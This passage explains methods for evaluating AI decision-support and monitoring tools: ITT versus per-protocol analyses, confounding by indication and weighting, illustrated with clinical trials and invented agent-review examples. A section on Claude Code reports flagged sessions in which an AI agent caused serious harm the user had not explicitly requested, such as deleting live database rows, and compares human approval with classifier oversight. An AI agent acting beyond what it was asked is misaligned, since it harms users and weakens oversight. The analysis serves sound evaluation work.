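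The model may also weight patients differently than the raw counts do. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) warns that mixed-effects models can give more weight to smaller clusters, here clinicians who saw few patients. Blette and Kahan (2025), in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials*, explain that this weighting biases the estimate when outcomes or treatment effects depend on cluster size. Failure counts by clinic and by clinician would show how much each mechanism contributed.

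The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because the clinics are clearly imbalanced and the raw comparison does not account for that. It is still weak evidence of benefit. Its interval includes the possibility of no effect, and because adjustment changes the direction of the result, the estimate depends heavily on the model being right.

The trial was also too small to detect an effect of that size. Its designers planned for the tool to halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. They multiplied the sample by 1.5 to allow for clustering, with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.006. By the formulas above, detecting a 23% fall would take about 19,000 patients per arm, four times as many as the trial had. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The paper gives a similar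 figure, more than 100,000, for rarer events such as hospitalisation and death.

Spillover may also have narrowed the gap between the arms. Clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. Some clinicians in the control arm may have learned from the earlier version of the tool, which Penda had introduced in 2024.

### Patients left out of the analysis

Agweyu and colleagues describe their main analysis as ITT, but it leaves out many of the patients who enrolled. Of 10,591 who were eligible and consented, the analysis includes 9,347. The other 1,244 fall into five groups:

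| Reason for exclusion | Patients | Risk to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician had not consented to take part | 570 | Little, as these clinicians were outside the trial |
| Clinicians from both arms saw the patient | 306 | Some, if an alert prompted the clinician to call in a colleague |
| Several clinicians from one arm saw the patient | 254 | Probably little, with 130 in the offered arm and 124 in the control arm |
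| The patient withdrew or could not be reached | 101 | Some, as the offered arm lost 61 to follow-up and the control arm 29 |
| Staff could not link the patient to a record | 13 | Little, given the number |

The 306 patients seen by both arms have no single assignment, so any way of handling them has drawbacks. Excluding the 254 encounters is harder to justify, because each of those patients saw clinicians from only one arm. The paper is also inconsistent about this exclusion, since its methods section describes keeping protocol deviations in the ITT analysis, while its results section describes removing these encounters. Follow-up is missing for only about 1% of patients, but each arm had only about 100 failures, so a few dozen unknown outcomes could matter.

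Researchers often use the ITT label loosely. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* examined trials published in four leading medical journals in 2008. Of those that claimed an ITT analysis, 22% excluded participants who did not receive their assigned treatment, compared with 13% in an earlier review of trials from 1999. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* advises researchers to define exactly whom each analysis includes and to avoid labels such as "modified intention-to-treat" and "per protocol".

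A configuration error also temporarily gave some control-arm clinicians access to AI Consult, which affected 45 encounters. An ITT analysis keeps such encounters in the control arm. The researchers also ran a per-protocol analysis, which differed from the main one by only 33 control encounters, presumably those of the 45 that remained after the earlier exclusions. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77.

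That agreement is not evidence of what would happen if clinicians followed the tool's advice. The protocol allowed them to ignore it, so a clinician who dismissed every red alert was still complying fully. There was therefore no reason to remove anyone from the offered arm.

### Blood clots at a children's hospital

An earlier trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had a more obvious problem with people not following advice. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) tested a statistical model that calculated each child's risk of a blood clot every day. When the risk reached 2.5% in the offered arm, a blood specialist on the research team was to check the child's record and, where appropriate, advise the treating doctors to start a preventive blood thinner.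 In the control arm, doctors decided without this help.

Clots developed in 77 of 8,717 hospital stays in the offered arm (0.9%) and 58 of 8,710 in the control arm (0.7%). The offered arm had 2.2 more clots per 1,000 stays (95% confidence interval: 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more). The analysis excluded stays in which the child was already taking a blood thinner on the first day. This is a milder departure from ITT than some in Kenya, because the specialists' advice had little chance to influence these prescriptions.

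Doctors followed the recommendation in 74 of 287 stays (25.8%). Walker and colleagues think this was the main reason the trial found no benefit. Walker said in an account by Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the result wasn't a failure of the model. Walker told Vanderbilt Health that some hospital services accepted the advice readily, while others said they would never follow it.

But doctors' refusals can't account for most of the missing benefit. The researchers had designed the trial to detect about four fewer clots per 1,000 stays, or 35 fewer in an arm of this size. Doctors declined the advice in 213 stays, and only nine of those children developed clots, so even if every doctor had agreed and the drug had worked perfectly, it would have prevented at most nine more.

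Most of the flagged stays that did not lead to treatment were lost before doctors received any advice. The model flagged 974 stays in the offered arm as high-risk, but the specialists worked only on weekdays and reviewed 490 of them. They judged 203 of those children unsuitable for the drug, for instance because of a bleeding risk or an imminent discharge. The 74 children treated on their advice were under 8% of those flagged. Reviewing records at weekends would raise that share, as would persuading more doctors to follow the advice.

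### Two readings of a null result

When a trial finds no clear effect, critics of the tool may conclude that it does not work and its makers that nobody used it. The ITT estimate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Separating them requires data on the steps between the offer and the outcome:

| What to find out | AI Consult | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the advice was sound | Experts rated 91.8% of 1,000 red-alert outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | The model flagged 50 of the 58 control-arm stays in which a clot developed |
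| Whether people acted on it | Clinicians followed 19.5% of the 1,000 fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all | Doctors followed 25.8% of recommendations |
| Whether care differed between the arms | Experts rated notes and treatment plans higher with the tool, but there was no clear difference in the appropriateness of prescriptions | Children received preventive blood thinners in 2.7% of stays, against 1.8% |
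| Which effects remain plausible | From 13 fewer to 1 more treatment failure per 1,000 patients | From 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more clots per 1,000 stays |

At Vanderbilt, offering the tool changed treatment in fewer than one stay in 100, so the trial provides little evidence on whether preventive blood thinners work in children whom the model flags. It provides clearer evidence on what a hospital would gain by buying the same arrangement, with the same weekday staffing and reluctant doctors, because the confidence interval excludes preventing more than 0.4 clots per 1,000 stays.

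Clinicians in the Kenyan trial used the tool, at least partly following about three-quarters of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. But following the advice only partly may have fallen short of what patients needed. The panel judged the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. At most 232 of these were outright refusals, so the panel must also have faulted hundreds of decisions to follow the advice in part or in full.

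The better ratings for notes and plans are weaker evidence of better care than they appear, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record without treating the patient differently. The trial was too small to show whether the tool works, and the plausible range of effects still includes a substantial benefit.

If the tool runs silently in the control arm, recording alerts without showing them to anyone, the analyst can compare outcomes between the arms among only the cases with an alert. This excludes most cases in which the tool could have made no difference. Alerts must depend only on information from before the tool's first intervention, or the tool could change which cases enter the comparison. Vanderbilt's model scored children in both arms. Among stays flagged as high-risk at any point, clots developed in 71 of 974 in the offered arm (7.3%) and 50 of 932 in the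 control arm (5.4%), so restricting the comparison to these stays did not reveal a benefit.

Even a silent run can't show what would happen if operators acted on more of the alerts. To estimate that, an evaluator needs variation in how often operators act, ideally from a second lottery that assigns some of them to a stricter rule or stronger encouragement.

### Why the result may not carry over to another site

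An ITT effect depends on how consistently the people in the trial adhere to their assignment. *Generalizing and transporting inferences about the effects of treatment assignment subject to non-adherence* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Hernán, 2022) describes two ways in which this can mislead someone who applies the result elsewhere. The trial itself may raise adherence, for example through regular monitoring visits that ordinary patients wouldn't get. Or unrecorded traits may influence both who joins the trial and who adheres, as when teams already keen on safety are more likely to volunteer to test a safety tool and to use it consistently.

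In both cases, trial data and the background characteristics of the new population are not enough to determine the effect of the offer there. Dahabreh and colleagues show that in the first case researchers can still estimate the combined effect of the offer and the trial's extra activities. A firm could use that estimate if it were willing to copy the activities as well as buy the tool.

The effect of offering the tool may not grow in proportion to take-up. Suppose a second firm does the same work as the first, but its operators review 30% of tasks, three times the first firm's share. The extra reviews cover tasks that the first firm's operators left alone, where the incident rate is about 1%. Even if those reviews prevented every incident, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to the first firm's 0.3-point reduction, so the total reduction could not exceed 0.5 points. Tripling the first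 firm's effect would give 0.9 points, which is too high.

The offer can also have very different effects at two sites with the same take-up. If operators at a third firm reviewed 10% of tasks at random, and reviews did nothing for harmless tasks, the offer would lower incidents by 0.03 points, a tenth of the first firm's result. *Transportability of Principal Causal Effects* (2024) notes more generally that an effect estimated in a trial may not hold in a new population with a different pattern of adherence.

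When nobody knows how often people at the new site will use the tool, an evaluator can calculate the effect under a range of assumptions. *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population when trial participation impacts adherence* (2025) proposes a method in which the analyst specifies how adherence at the new site compares with adherence in the trial, and can let that comparison vary with patients' characteristics. The paper applies the method to two medications for opioid use disorder. An evaluator of a monitoring tool could similarly set separate take-up rates for, say, database deletions and formatting fixes, since an overall rate would treat the first and third firms as identical.

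## Why comparing used with unused cases misleads

In the invented trial, comparing the tasks that operators reviewed with those they didn't makes a useful tool look harmful. The log of button presses, which isn't used in an ITT analysis, shows that operators reviewed 2,000 tasks in the offered arm and left 18,000 unreviewed. An analyst who wants to know what a review achieves may compare these two groups because that seems a more direct test of the tool than comparing whole arms in which most tasks went unreviewed.

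### Two tempting comparisons

Incidents occurred on 60 of the 2,000 reviewed tasks (3.0%) and on 180 of the 18,000 unreviewed ones (1.0%). This as-treated comparison makes review appear to triple the risk. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A larger trial would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias.

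The analyst might instead compare the reviewed tasks with the whole control arm, where the incident rate was 1.5%, and review would then seem to double the risk. Researchers often call this comparison a per-protocol analysis because it keeps only the cases in which people did what the trial intended for their arm. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* calls the label a misnomer. The comparison doesn't estimate the true per-protocol effect, because operators chose the 2,000 reviewed tasks and nobody selected similar tasks in the control arm.

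The hidden cells of the invented data give the right answer. Without a review, the reviewed tasks would have had an incident rate of 6%, so the tool halved their risk. Each tempting comparison adds that effect to a difference that existed before anyone pressed the button:

apparent effect = effect of a review on the reviewed tasks + difference in risk between the two groups if nobody had reviewed anything

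| Reviewed tasks compared with | Effect of a review | Difference without reviews | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed tasks in the offered arm | 3% − 6% = −3 points | 6% − 1% = +5 points | +2 points |
| The whole control arm | 3% − 6% = −3 points | 6% − 1.5% = +4.5 points | +1.5 points |
| Control tasks that operators would have reviewed | 3% − 6% = −3 points | 6% − 6% = 0 | −3 points |

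Only the last comparison is fair, but the analyst can't identify those control tasks.

Epidemiologists call this problem confounding by indication. In medicine, an indication is a reason to give a treatment, and patients who receive a drug are often sicker than those who don't. Similarly, operators use the tool when a task worries them, so the better they are at spotting danger, the worse the tool looks. If they had chosen tasks at random, the middle column would be zero in every row.

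### When careful people use the tool more

The bias can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose another firm buys a tool whose reviews have no effect on incidents. Careful operators handle half of the firm's 20,000 tasks and have incidents on 0.5% of them, while hurried operators handle the other half and have incidents on 2.5%. The careful operators review 1,800 tasks and the hurried ones review 200, with both groups picking which tasks to review at random. The reviewed tasks then have 14 incidents (0.7%) and the unreviewed tasks have 286 (1.6%), so the tool seems to cut the risk by more than half.

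In medicine this is called healthy-adherer bias, and the best-known example comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial that enrolled 8,341 men with a previous heart attack between 1966 and 1969. Men who took their pills reliably were less likely to die within five years, even when the pills were a placebo. Among men given the drug clofibrate, five-year mortality was 15.0% for those who took at least 80% of their pills and 24.6% for those who took less, according to the James Lind Library. Among men given a placebo, mortality was 15.1% for those who took their pills reliably and 28.2% for those who did not. The project's researchers published the placebo comparison in 1980, and adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial made little difference. Comparing only the men given clofibrate would therefore make the drug look powerful even if it had no effect.

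*A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that about a third of the men in each arm took less than 80% of their pills. Combining that share with the mortality figures gives a mortality of 19.4% for the whole placebo arm. Later accounts give 20.9%, presumably because the adherence analysis left some men out. This discrepancy doesn't matter because the gap in mortality between reliable and unreliable placebo takers is far larger.

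A placebo is unlikely to prevent deaths, so lower mortality among people who take one reliably probably reflects other differences between them and people who don't. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study in which reliable placebo takers also had fewer vehicle and workplace accidents. An evaluator of a monitoring tool can make a similar comparison using incidents that the tool could not have prevented, such as faults in work it never checks. If frequent users have fewer of those too, some of the tool's apparent benefit comes from the kind of operator who uses it often.

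For decades, many statisticians took the placebo result as proof that no adjustment could make people who adhere comparable with people who don't. Murray and Hernán (2018) challenged that conclusion in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. They used a weighting method to adjust for characteristics recorded at the start and for information from the men's follow-up visits every four months, such as new symptoms and other medicines. This reduced the gap in mortality to between −0.7 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The intervals around those estimates are wide (one runs from −12.2 to 10.7), so a sizeable gap could remain.

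Their result fits the explanation that some men stopped taking their pills because they were becoming ill. If so, a record of each man's health on the first day would miss much of the difference between the two groups. The same could happen with operators. One who is careful in January may skip every review during a busy week in March, and an evaluator who rates diligence only once, at the start of the year, would miss that change.

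### Tasks that fail before anyone can review them

Another bias comes from timing. Operators can review a task only while it is running, so a task that goes wrong early can count as unreviewed because it failed before anyone reviewed it. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because a patient who receives a treatment six months into a study must have survived those six months.

Suppose 1,000 agent tasks each last two hours, and operators decide after the first hour whether to run a review. Twenty tasks have an incident in the first hour and stop. Operators choose half of the remaining 980 at random for review, and the reviews are again useless, so 10 incidents follow in each group of 490. An analyst who sorts all 1,000 tasks by whether a review ran finds 10 incidents in 490 reviewed tasks (2.0%) and 30 in 510 unreviewed ones (5.9%), only because the unreviewed group includes the 20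 tasks that stopped before a review could run.

The analyst can correct this by starting the count at the same point in a task for both groups. If the analyst includes only tasks still running after an hour, and only incidents after that point, the rates are equal. This is harder when operators can press the button at any time, because the analyst must then compare each reviewed task with tasks that had run just as long without a review.

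Duration can also make a tool look worse if operators mostly check unusually long runs, which have more time in which to go wrong.

### Sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better when they receive antibiotics early. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, scans hospital records for signs of sepsis and puts an icon beside the names of patients who may have it. A clinician can open the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis. In 2022, the system's developers and their colleagues published a study of 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics.

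In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. That was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies mortality of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. The researchers adjusted these figures for the patients' presentation and severity of illness.

All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares two responses to the tool and can't show what a hospital gains by installing it. The comparison of responses also has a problem, because confirming an alert means agreeing that the patient has sepsis. A doctor who already suspected sepsis would probably confirm the alert quickly, and would have ordered antibiotics quickly without it. The unconfirmed group includes patients whose doctors dismissed the alert, answered it late or never answered it. Some of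 those doctors had failed to recognise the disease, and their patients would have fared worse with or without TREWS.

An analysis of how clinicians used TREWS between 2018 and 2020 suggests other ways the groups might differ. Among patients with sepsis, clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient lacked the typical symptoms or had a severe acute illness, or if the alert arrived in the evening or at night. They were less likely to respond within three hours when the unit had received many alerts in the previous day. A busy night team may also be slower with the rest of a patient's care, and adjusting for the patient's condition doesn't account for how busy the staff were.

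These influences would make prompt confirmation look more valuable than it is. Doctors may also respond fastest to patients who are visibly deteriorating and more likely to die, which would make it look less valuable. The researchers adjusted for severity, which should reduce this second bias more than the first, so the reported benefit is more likely to be too large than too small. A patient who died before anyone could confirm the alert would count as unconfirmed, but this probably explains little of the benefit because few deaths are likely to fall within a three-hour window.

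The researchers reported an "association" and concluded that early warning systems "have the potential to" improve outcomes. Later accounts have been less careful. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, treats the 3.3 points as a reduction caused by acting on the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) calls the study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality", but it was a cohort study, in which researchers follow patients without assigning them to groups.

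*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, another 2025 review, labels it correctly. The review also describes a randomised trial of a different sepsis alert in Thailand, where 68% of patients with the alert received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. That makes it more believable that such alerts speed up treatment, but it doesn't show how many deaths TREWS prevents. The TREWS study does establish that patients with unconfirmed alerts are a high-risk group, which could help a hospital decide where to send extra staff.

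### Mayo Clinic's heart-function tool

Another comparison of clinicians who did and didn't follow an AI tool comes from within a randomised trial. Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, developed an algorithm that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. It looks for low ejection fraction, a sign that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors then need an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, to confirm the problem.

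*Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues, 2022) studied 165 clinicians in the trial arm offered the algorithm, who received a notification when it flagged a patient. The 41 "high adopters" diagnosed low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients, compared with 16.9% for the 124 "low adopters". Rushlow told Clinical Lab Products that the team "did not expect to see a full doubling of the diagnosis rate".

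The doubling is less surprising given how the researchers defined adoption. They counted a clinician as adopting the tool if he or she ordered an echocardiogram after an alert, and an echocardiogram reveals a low ejection fraction. High adopters were by definition the clinicians who most often ordered the test that produces the diagnosis. Some of them might have ordered as many echocardiograms without the alerts.

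The headline figure, a doubling of the diagnosis rate, also overstates the paper's own estimate. Diagnosis rates of 33.9% and 16.9% give an odds ratio of about 2.5, but Rushlow and colleagues report 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.17), presumably after adjustment. Applied to the low adopters' rate of 16.9%, that ratio gives a diagnosis rate of about 25%, an increase of about half.

Random assignment gives a cleaner estimate of what the alerts did. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the main result of the trial, which randomised 120 primary care teams. The algorithm also ran silently in the control arm, so the researchers could compare flagged patients in both arms:

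| Patients with a positive result from the algorithm | Offered arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Received an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days | 19.5% | 14.5% |

The alerts raised the diagnosis rate by 5 percentage points among flagged patients, and from 1.6% to 2.1% among all patients with an electrocardiogram. Clinicians in the control arm also ordered many of these scans without prompting.

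The 5-point effect is an average over clinicians who followed the alerts and clinicians who ignored them, so the benefit of following an alert could be larger than 5 points. The 17-point gap between high and low adopters doesn't isolate that benefit, because it mixes any benefit of following alerts with clinicians' habits and differences between their patients. High adopters tended to have less complex patients, which could widen or narrow the gap. They also saw few flagged patients. The overall rate of 19.5% implies that they saw about 15% of the roughly 700 in their arm, or two or three each, so a clinician could count as a high adopter because two patients happened to have obvious symptoms.

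Mayo's researchers could test how much of the gap comes from habit by treating the control arm like the placebo arm of the Coronary Drug Project. They would rank control clinicians by how often they ordered echocardiograms for patients whom the algorithm had silently flagged. If the top quarter also diagnosed twice as many patients as the rest, the alerts could not explain that difference. The adopter study is useful for planning training because it found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants were more often high adopters than physicians were, and family medicine clinicians more often than those in internal medicine.

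Later evidence on the commercial version is thin. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software* lists another randomised trial as terminated. However, Medical Xpress (2021) reported that Mayo had also licensed the algorithm to Eko for hand-held devices placed on the chest. Researchers have since tested an Eko stethoscope that checks for heart failure in a large British trial.

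That trial, TRICORDER, gave the stethoscopes to about half of 205 general practices. Its protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, left their use to clinicians' discretion. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reported that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. But the intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis found no increase. Practices given stethoscopes detected heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, pointed out that an earlier conference presentation had led with the per-protocol comparison, and that only the analysis had changed since.

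The patients examined with the stethoscope had symptoms of heart failure, so doctors would have diagnosed many of them anyway. Here confounding by indication makes the tool look better than it is, whereas in the imaginary firm it made the tool look harmful. The direction of the bias depends on the outcome measured. Operators use a tool on cases where they suspect trouble, so those cases have both more incidents, which an evaluator counts against the tool, and more diagnoses, which count in its favour. The stethoscope may still have benefited the patients examined despite the null result, because practices that seldom used it would have diluted any benefit.

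### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode, in which a classifier does the checking. Users chose the mode, and software then narrowed the sample, because Anthropic included only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model then graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

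Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, and its example of that level is deleting rows from a live company database. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose the mode, and may have based their choice on how dangerous the work was. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Harm of level 7 or above is most likely in those sessions, so users who took that advice would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, which gives it more opportunities to do damage in each session. That would count against auto mode in a comparison by session.

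Counting only flagged sessions adds a problem that would remain even if users had chosen the mode by tossing a coin. The percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. In this invented example, the two modes are equally safe:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
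| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if, for example, the safety systems also flag an action that the classifier blocks. The session would then count as harmless in the comparison and lower auto mode's percentage. Anthropic's figures could instead understate auto mode's advantage. If the safety systems had flagged only 500 auto-mode sessions, 2.4% of them would be 12 harmful sessions, compared with 63. Anthropic's post doesn't include the total number of sessions in each mode or the share flagged, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

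The grading model could also introduce error by treating a user's approval of an action as evidence that the user had asked for it. This would leave some harmful actions out of the count for manual approval and make manual approval look safer. People could check for this by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode was used.

The 6.3% is still informative about manual approval. About one in 16 of these flagged sessions involved serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, despite the approval prompts, so a firm shouldn't assume that requiring approval prevents such harm. Anthropic's test with planted commands is better evidence of which mode is safer, because people and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands. Auto mode did better there too, though the people were paid testers working on someone else's project. To compare the modes in real work, Anthropic could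 have switched a random half of accounts to the new default first and counted serious harm across all their sessions, flagged or not.

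## The effect of following a rule of use: per-protocol analysis

A firm that is thinking of making reviews compulsory wants to know how many incidents would remain if every operator complied. Dahabreh, Ung and colleagues (2024) define the per-protocol effect in a trial as the effect of being assigned a treatment strategy and also receiving the treatment it specifies. For a monitoring tool, the strategy is a rule of use. If *Y*(*g*) is the result of a task handled under rule *g*, then

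per-protocol effect of *g* = E[*Y*(*g*)] − E[*Y*(no review)]

where E is the average over the same set of tasks in both terms. No one has yet followed the rule on every task, so the analyst has to estimate the first average from tasks on which operators happened to do what the rule would require.

### Writing the rule down first

The rule "review every task" has a different effect from "review every task that touches production" (the live systems customers use). Both are also incomplete, because a rule has to specify whether a review must finish before the agent's change takes effect, whether an operator may override a warning, and what happens when the tool is down.

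A small change in the rule can change the estimated effect a lot. *Per-protocol analysis of the ZINC trial for HIV disease among alcohol users* examined zinc supplements, using a health score on which lower is better. The estimated effect of zinc compared with placebo was −4.07 points under a rule of taking 70% of the pills, −8.01 at 80% and −12.34 at 90%. An analyst who chose the threshold after seeing these results could triple the apparent benefit by choosing 90% instead of 70%. Part of the trend may be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the 80% rule runs from −16.42 to 0.01.

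A sensible rule of use has exceptions. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (Murray, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart-failure trial whose protocol called for patients to take candesartan until they developed abnormal kidney function or low blood pressure, so patients who stopped for either reason were still following it. Similarly, at the children's hospital in Nashville, a rule of "treat every flagged child unless the specialist finds a reason not to" would count the 203 children judged unsuitable for the drug as correctly handled. But a rule can also be too loose to be informative, as in the Kenyan trial, where clinicians could ignore every alert and still comply.

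### A second invented example

Suppose the firm now offers the button on every task and logs 10,000 tasks, of which 1,000 touch production. Operators review 800 of the production tasks and 200 of the other 9,000. Without a review, 10% of production tasks and 1% of other tasks end in an incident. A review halves both risks.

In the raw data, there were 41 incidents in 1,000 reviewed tasks (4.1%) and 108 in 9,000 unreviewed ones (1.2%), so confounding by indication again makes a useful tool look harmful.

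Dropping the tasks on which operators broke the rule doesn't solve the problem. Under "review every task", that removes the 9,000 unreviewed tasks and leaves the same 4.1% incident rate. Four-fifths of the remaining tasks touch production, compared with a tenth of all the firm's tasks. Under "review production tasks only", operators broke the rule on 400 tasks, and the other 9,600 have an incident rate of 1.33%. This is close to the correct figure of 1.4% because operators already mostly follow this rule.

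Cole, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects*, note that researchers frequently drop people who break the rule, although this is valid only if the rule-breaking is random within each arm. Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young (2025), in *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance*, describe a trial of a breathing machine for pregnant women with sleep apnoea, in which only about a third of the women given the machine complied. The fall in blood pressure was 2.2 mmHg when the analysis included everyone and 3.2 mmHg when it dropped those who did not comply. That comparison can't separate the effect of the machine from differences between the women who kept using it and those who did not.

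### Weighting each task

Inverse-probability weighting lets each task represent similar tasks on which operators chose differently. The analyst starts by listing every factor that influenced the decision to use the tool and also affects the risk of an incident. In this example, the only such factor is whether the task touches production.

The analyst then estimates the probability of each choice for each kind of task. With a single yes-or-no factor, this only requires counting: operators reviewed 80% of production tasks and 2.2% of the others. With many factors, the analyst has to fit a statistical model, usually a logistic regression, and the model may be wrong. Each task then gets the weight

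*w* = 1 / P(*A* = *a* | *L* = *l*)

where *A* is the choice to review or not, *a* is what the operator did, and *L* is the recorded kind of task. The rarer the choice for that kind of task, the larger the weight.

| Tasks | Number | Incidents | Weight | Weighted tasks | Weighted incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, reviewed | 800 | 40 | 1.25 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Production, unreviewed | 200 | 20 | 5 | 1,000 | 100 |
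| Other, reviewed | 200 | 1 | 45 | 9,000 | 45 |
| Other, unreviewed | 8,800 | 88 | 1.02 | 9,000 | 90 |

Finally, the analyst calculates the weighted incident rate among tasks that operators handled as the rule requires. For "review every task", this rate is (50 + 45)/10,000 = 0.95%.

The method works because the weight cancels the operators' preferences. Tasks of kind *l* make up a share P(*l*) of the firm's work, and operators make choice *a* on a fraction P(*a* | *l*) of them. The weighted contribution of these tasks to the overall risk is therefore

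P(*l*) × P(*a* | *l*) × risk(*a*, *l*) × 1/P(*a* | *l*) = P(*l*) × risk(*a*, *l*)

which is what they would contribute if operators made that choice every time. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, calls the weighted cases a "pseudo-population". It also shows that weighting is equivalent to averaging the risks directly, a method called standardization. Here that gives 10% × 5% + 90% × 0.5%, again 0.95%.

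The same weights can be used to compare several rules:

| Rule | Reviews | Incidents | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 190 | 1.9% |
| Leave the choice to operators, as now | 1,000 | 149 | 1.49% |
| Review production tasks only | 1,000 | 140 | 1.4% |
| Review every task | 10,000 | 95 | 0.95% |

If operators used all 1,000 of their current reviews on production tasks, they would prevent nine more incidents. Reviewing every task would prevent a further 45, but it would take 9,000 more reviews, or 200 for each incident prevented, compared with 20 on production tasks.

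### Repeated decisions

Suppose an agent works for several hours and its operator can review the task at the end of each hour. The result of one review affects whether the operator runs another. A warning from the first review makes a second more likely and is also a sign of danger, so the analyst has to adjust for it. But some of the first review's benefit comes from the operator's response to that warning.

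Murray and colleagues call this treatment-confounder feedback. They give the example of epoetin, a drug that doctors dose according to a patient's haemoglobin level, which earlier doses have already changed. Ordinary regression is biased if it leaves out a factor like haemoglobin, and may also be biased if it includes it. Past alerts can also discourage use. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians responded more slowly to sepsis alerts after a day with many of them.

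Weighting can handle the feedback if the analyst multiplies the probabilities of successive choices:

*W* = 1 / [P(first choice | history so far) × P(second choice | history so far) × …]

Suppose operators review half of all tasks after the first hour. After the second hour, they review 80% of the tasks whose first review gave a warning and 20% of those whose first review was clean. A task reviewed both times has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 if the first review gave a warning and 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 if it was clean. The analysis uses the warning only to calculate the weights, so the estimated benefit still includes incidents that operators avoided by acting on the warning.

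To do this, the firm needs a record of each task's state at every decision. Murray and colleagues cite simulations in which the bias grew with the time between measurements. They also describe the g-formula, an alternative that models how cases develop and predicts their outcomes under the rule. It tends to give more precise results, but the analyst must correctly model every changing factor as well as the outcome.

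### Copying tasks and censoring the copies

Many rules, such as "review every production task within an hour of its start", allow some delay. A task that is still unreviewed after half an hour is consistent with both this rule and "never review". If the analyst assigns the task to a group only after seeing what the operator does, immortal time bias returns.

The clone-censor-weight method avoids this. The analyst makes a copy of each task for every rule the task is still consistent with, and follows each copy until the operator departs from that copy's rule. The analyst then censors the copy, so later events no longer count for it. The remaining copies get extra weight to replace similar copies that were censored. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which each patient has one copy under "always treat" and another under "never treat".

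The 1,000 two-hour tasks from the immortal time bias example illustrate this method. The two rules are "review after one hour if the task is still running" and "never review". Twenty incidents occur in the first hour, before operators could break either rule, so they count under both. Operators then review 490 of the remaining 980 tasks, chosen at random, and not the other 490. Under each rule, the analyst censors 490 copies and gives each remaining copy a weight of 2, so the 10 later incidents count as 20. The estimated risk is 40 in 1,000, or 4.0%, under both rules, which is correct because the reviews in that example had no effect.

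A single weight was enough there because operators chose at random. If signs of danger influence their choices, censoring without suitable weights has the same flaw as dropping rule-breakers, as *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects* explains.

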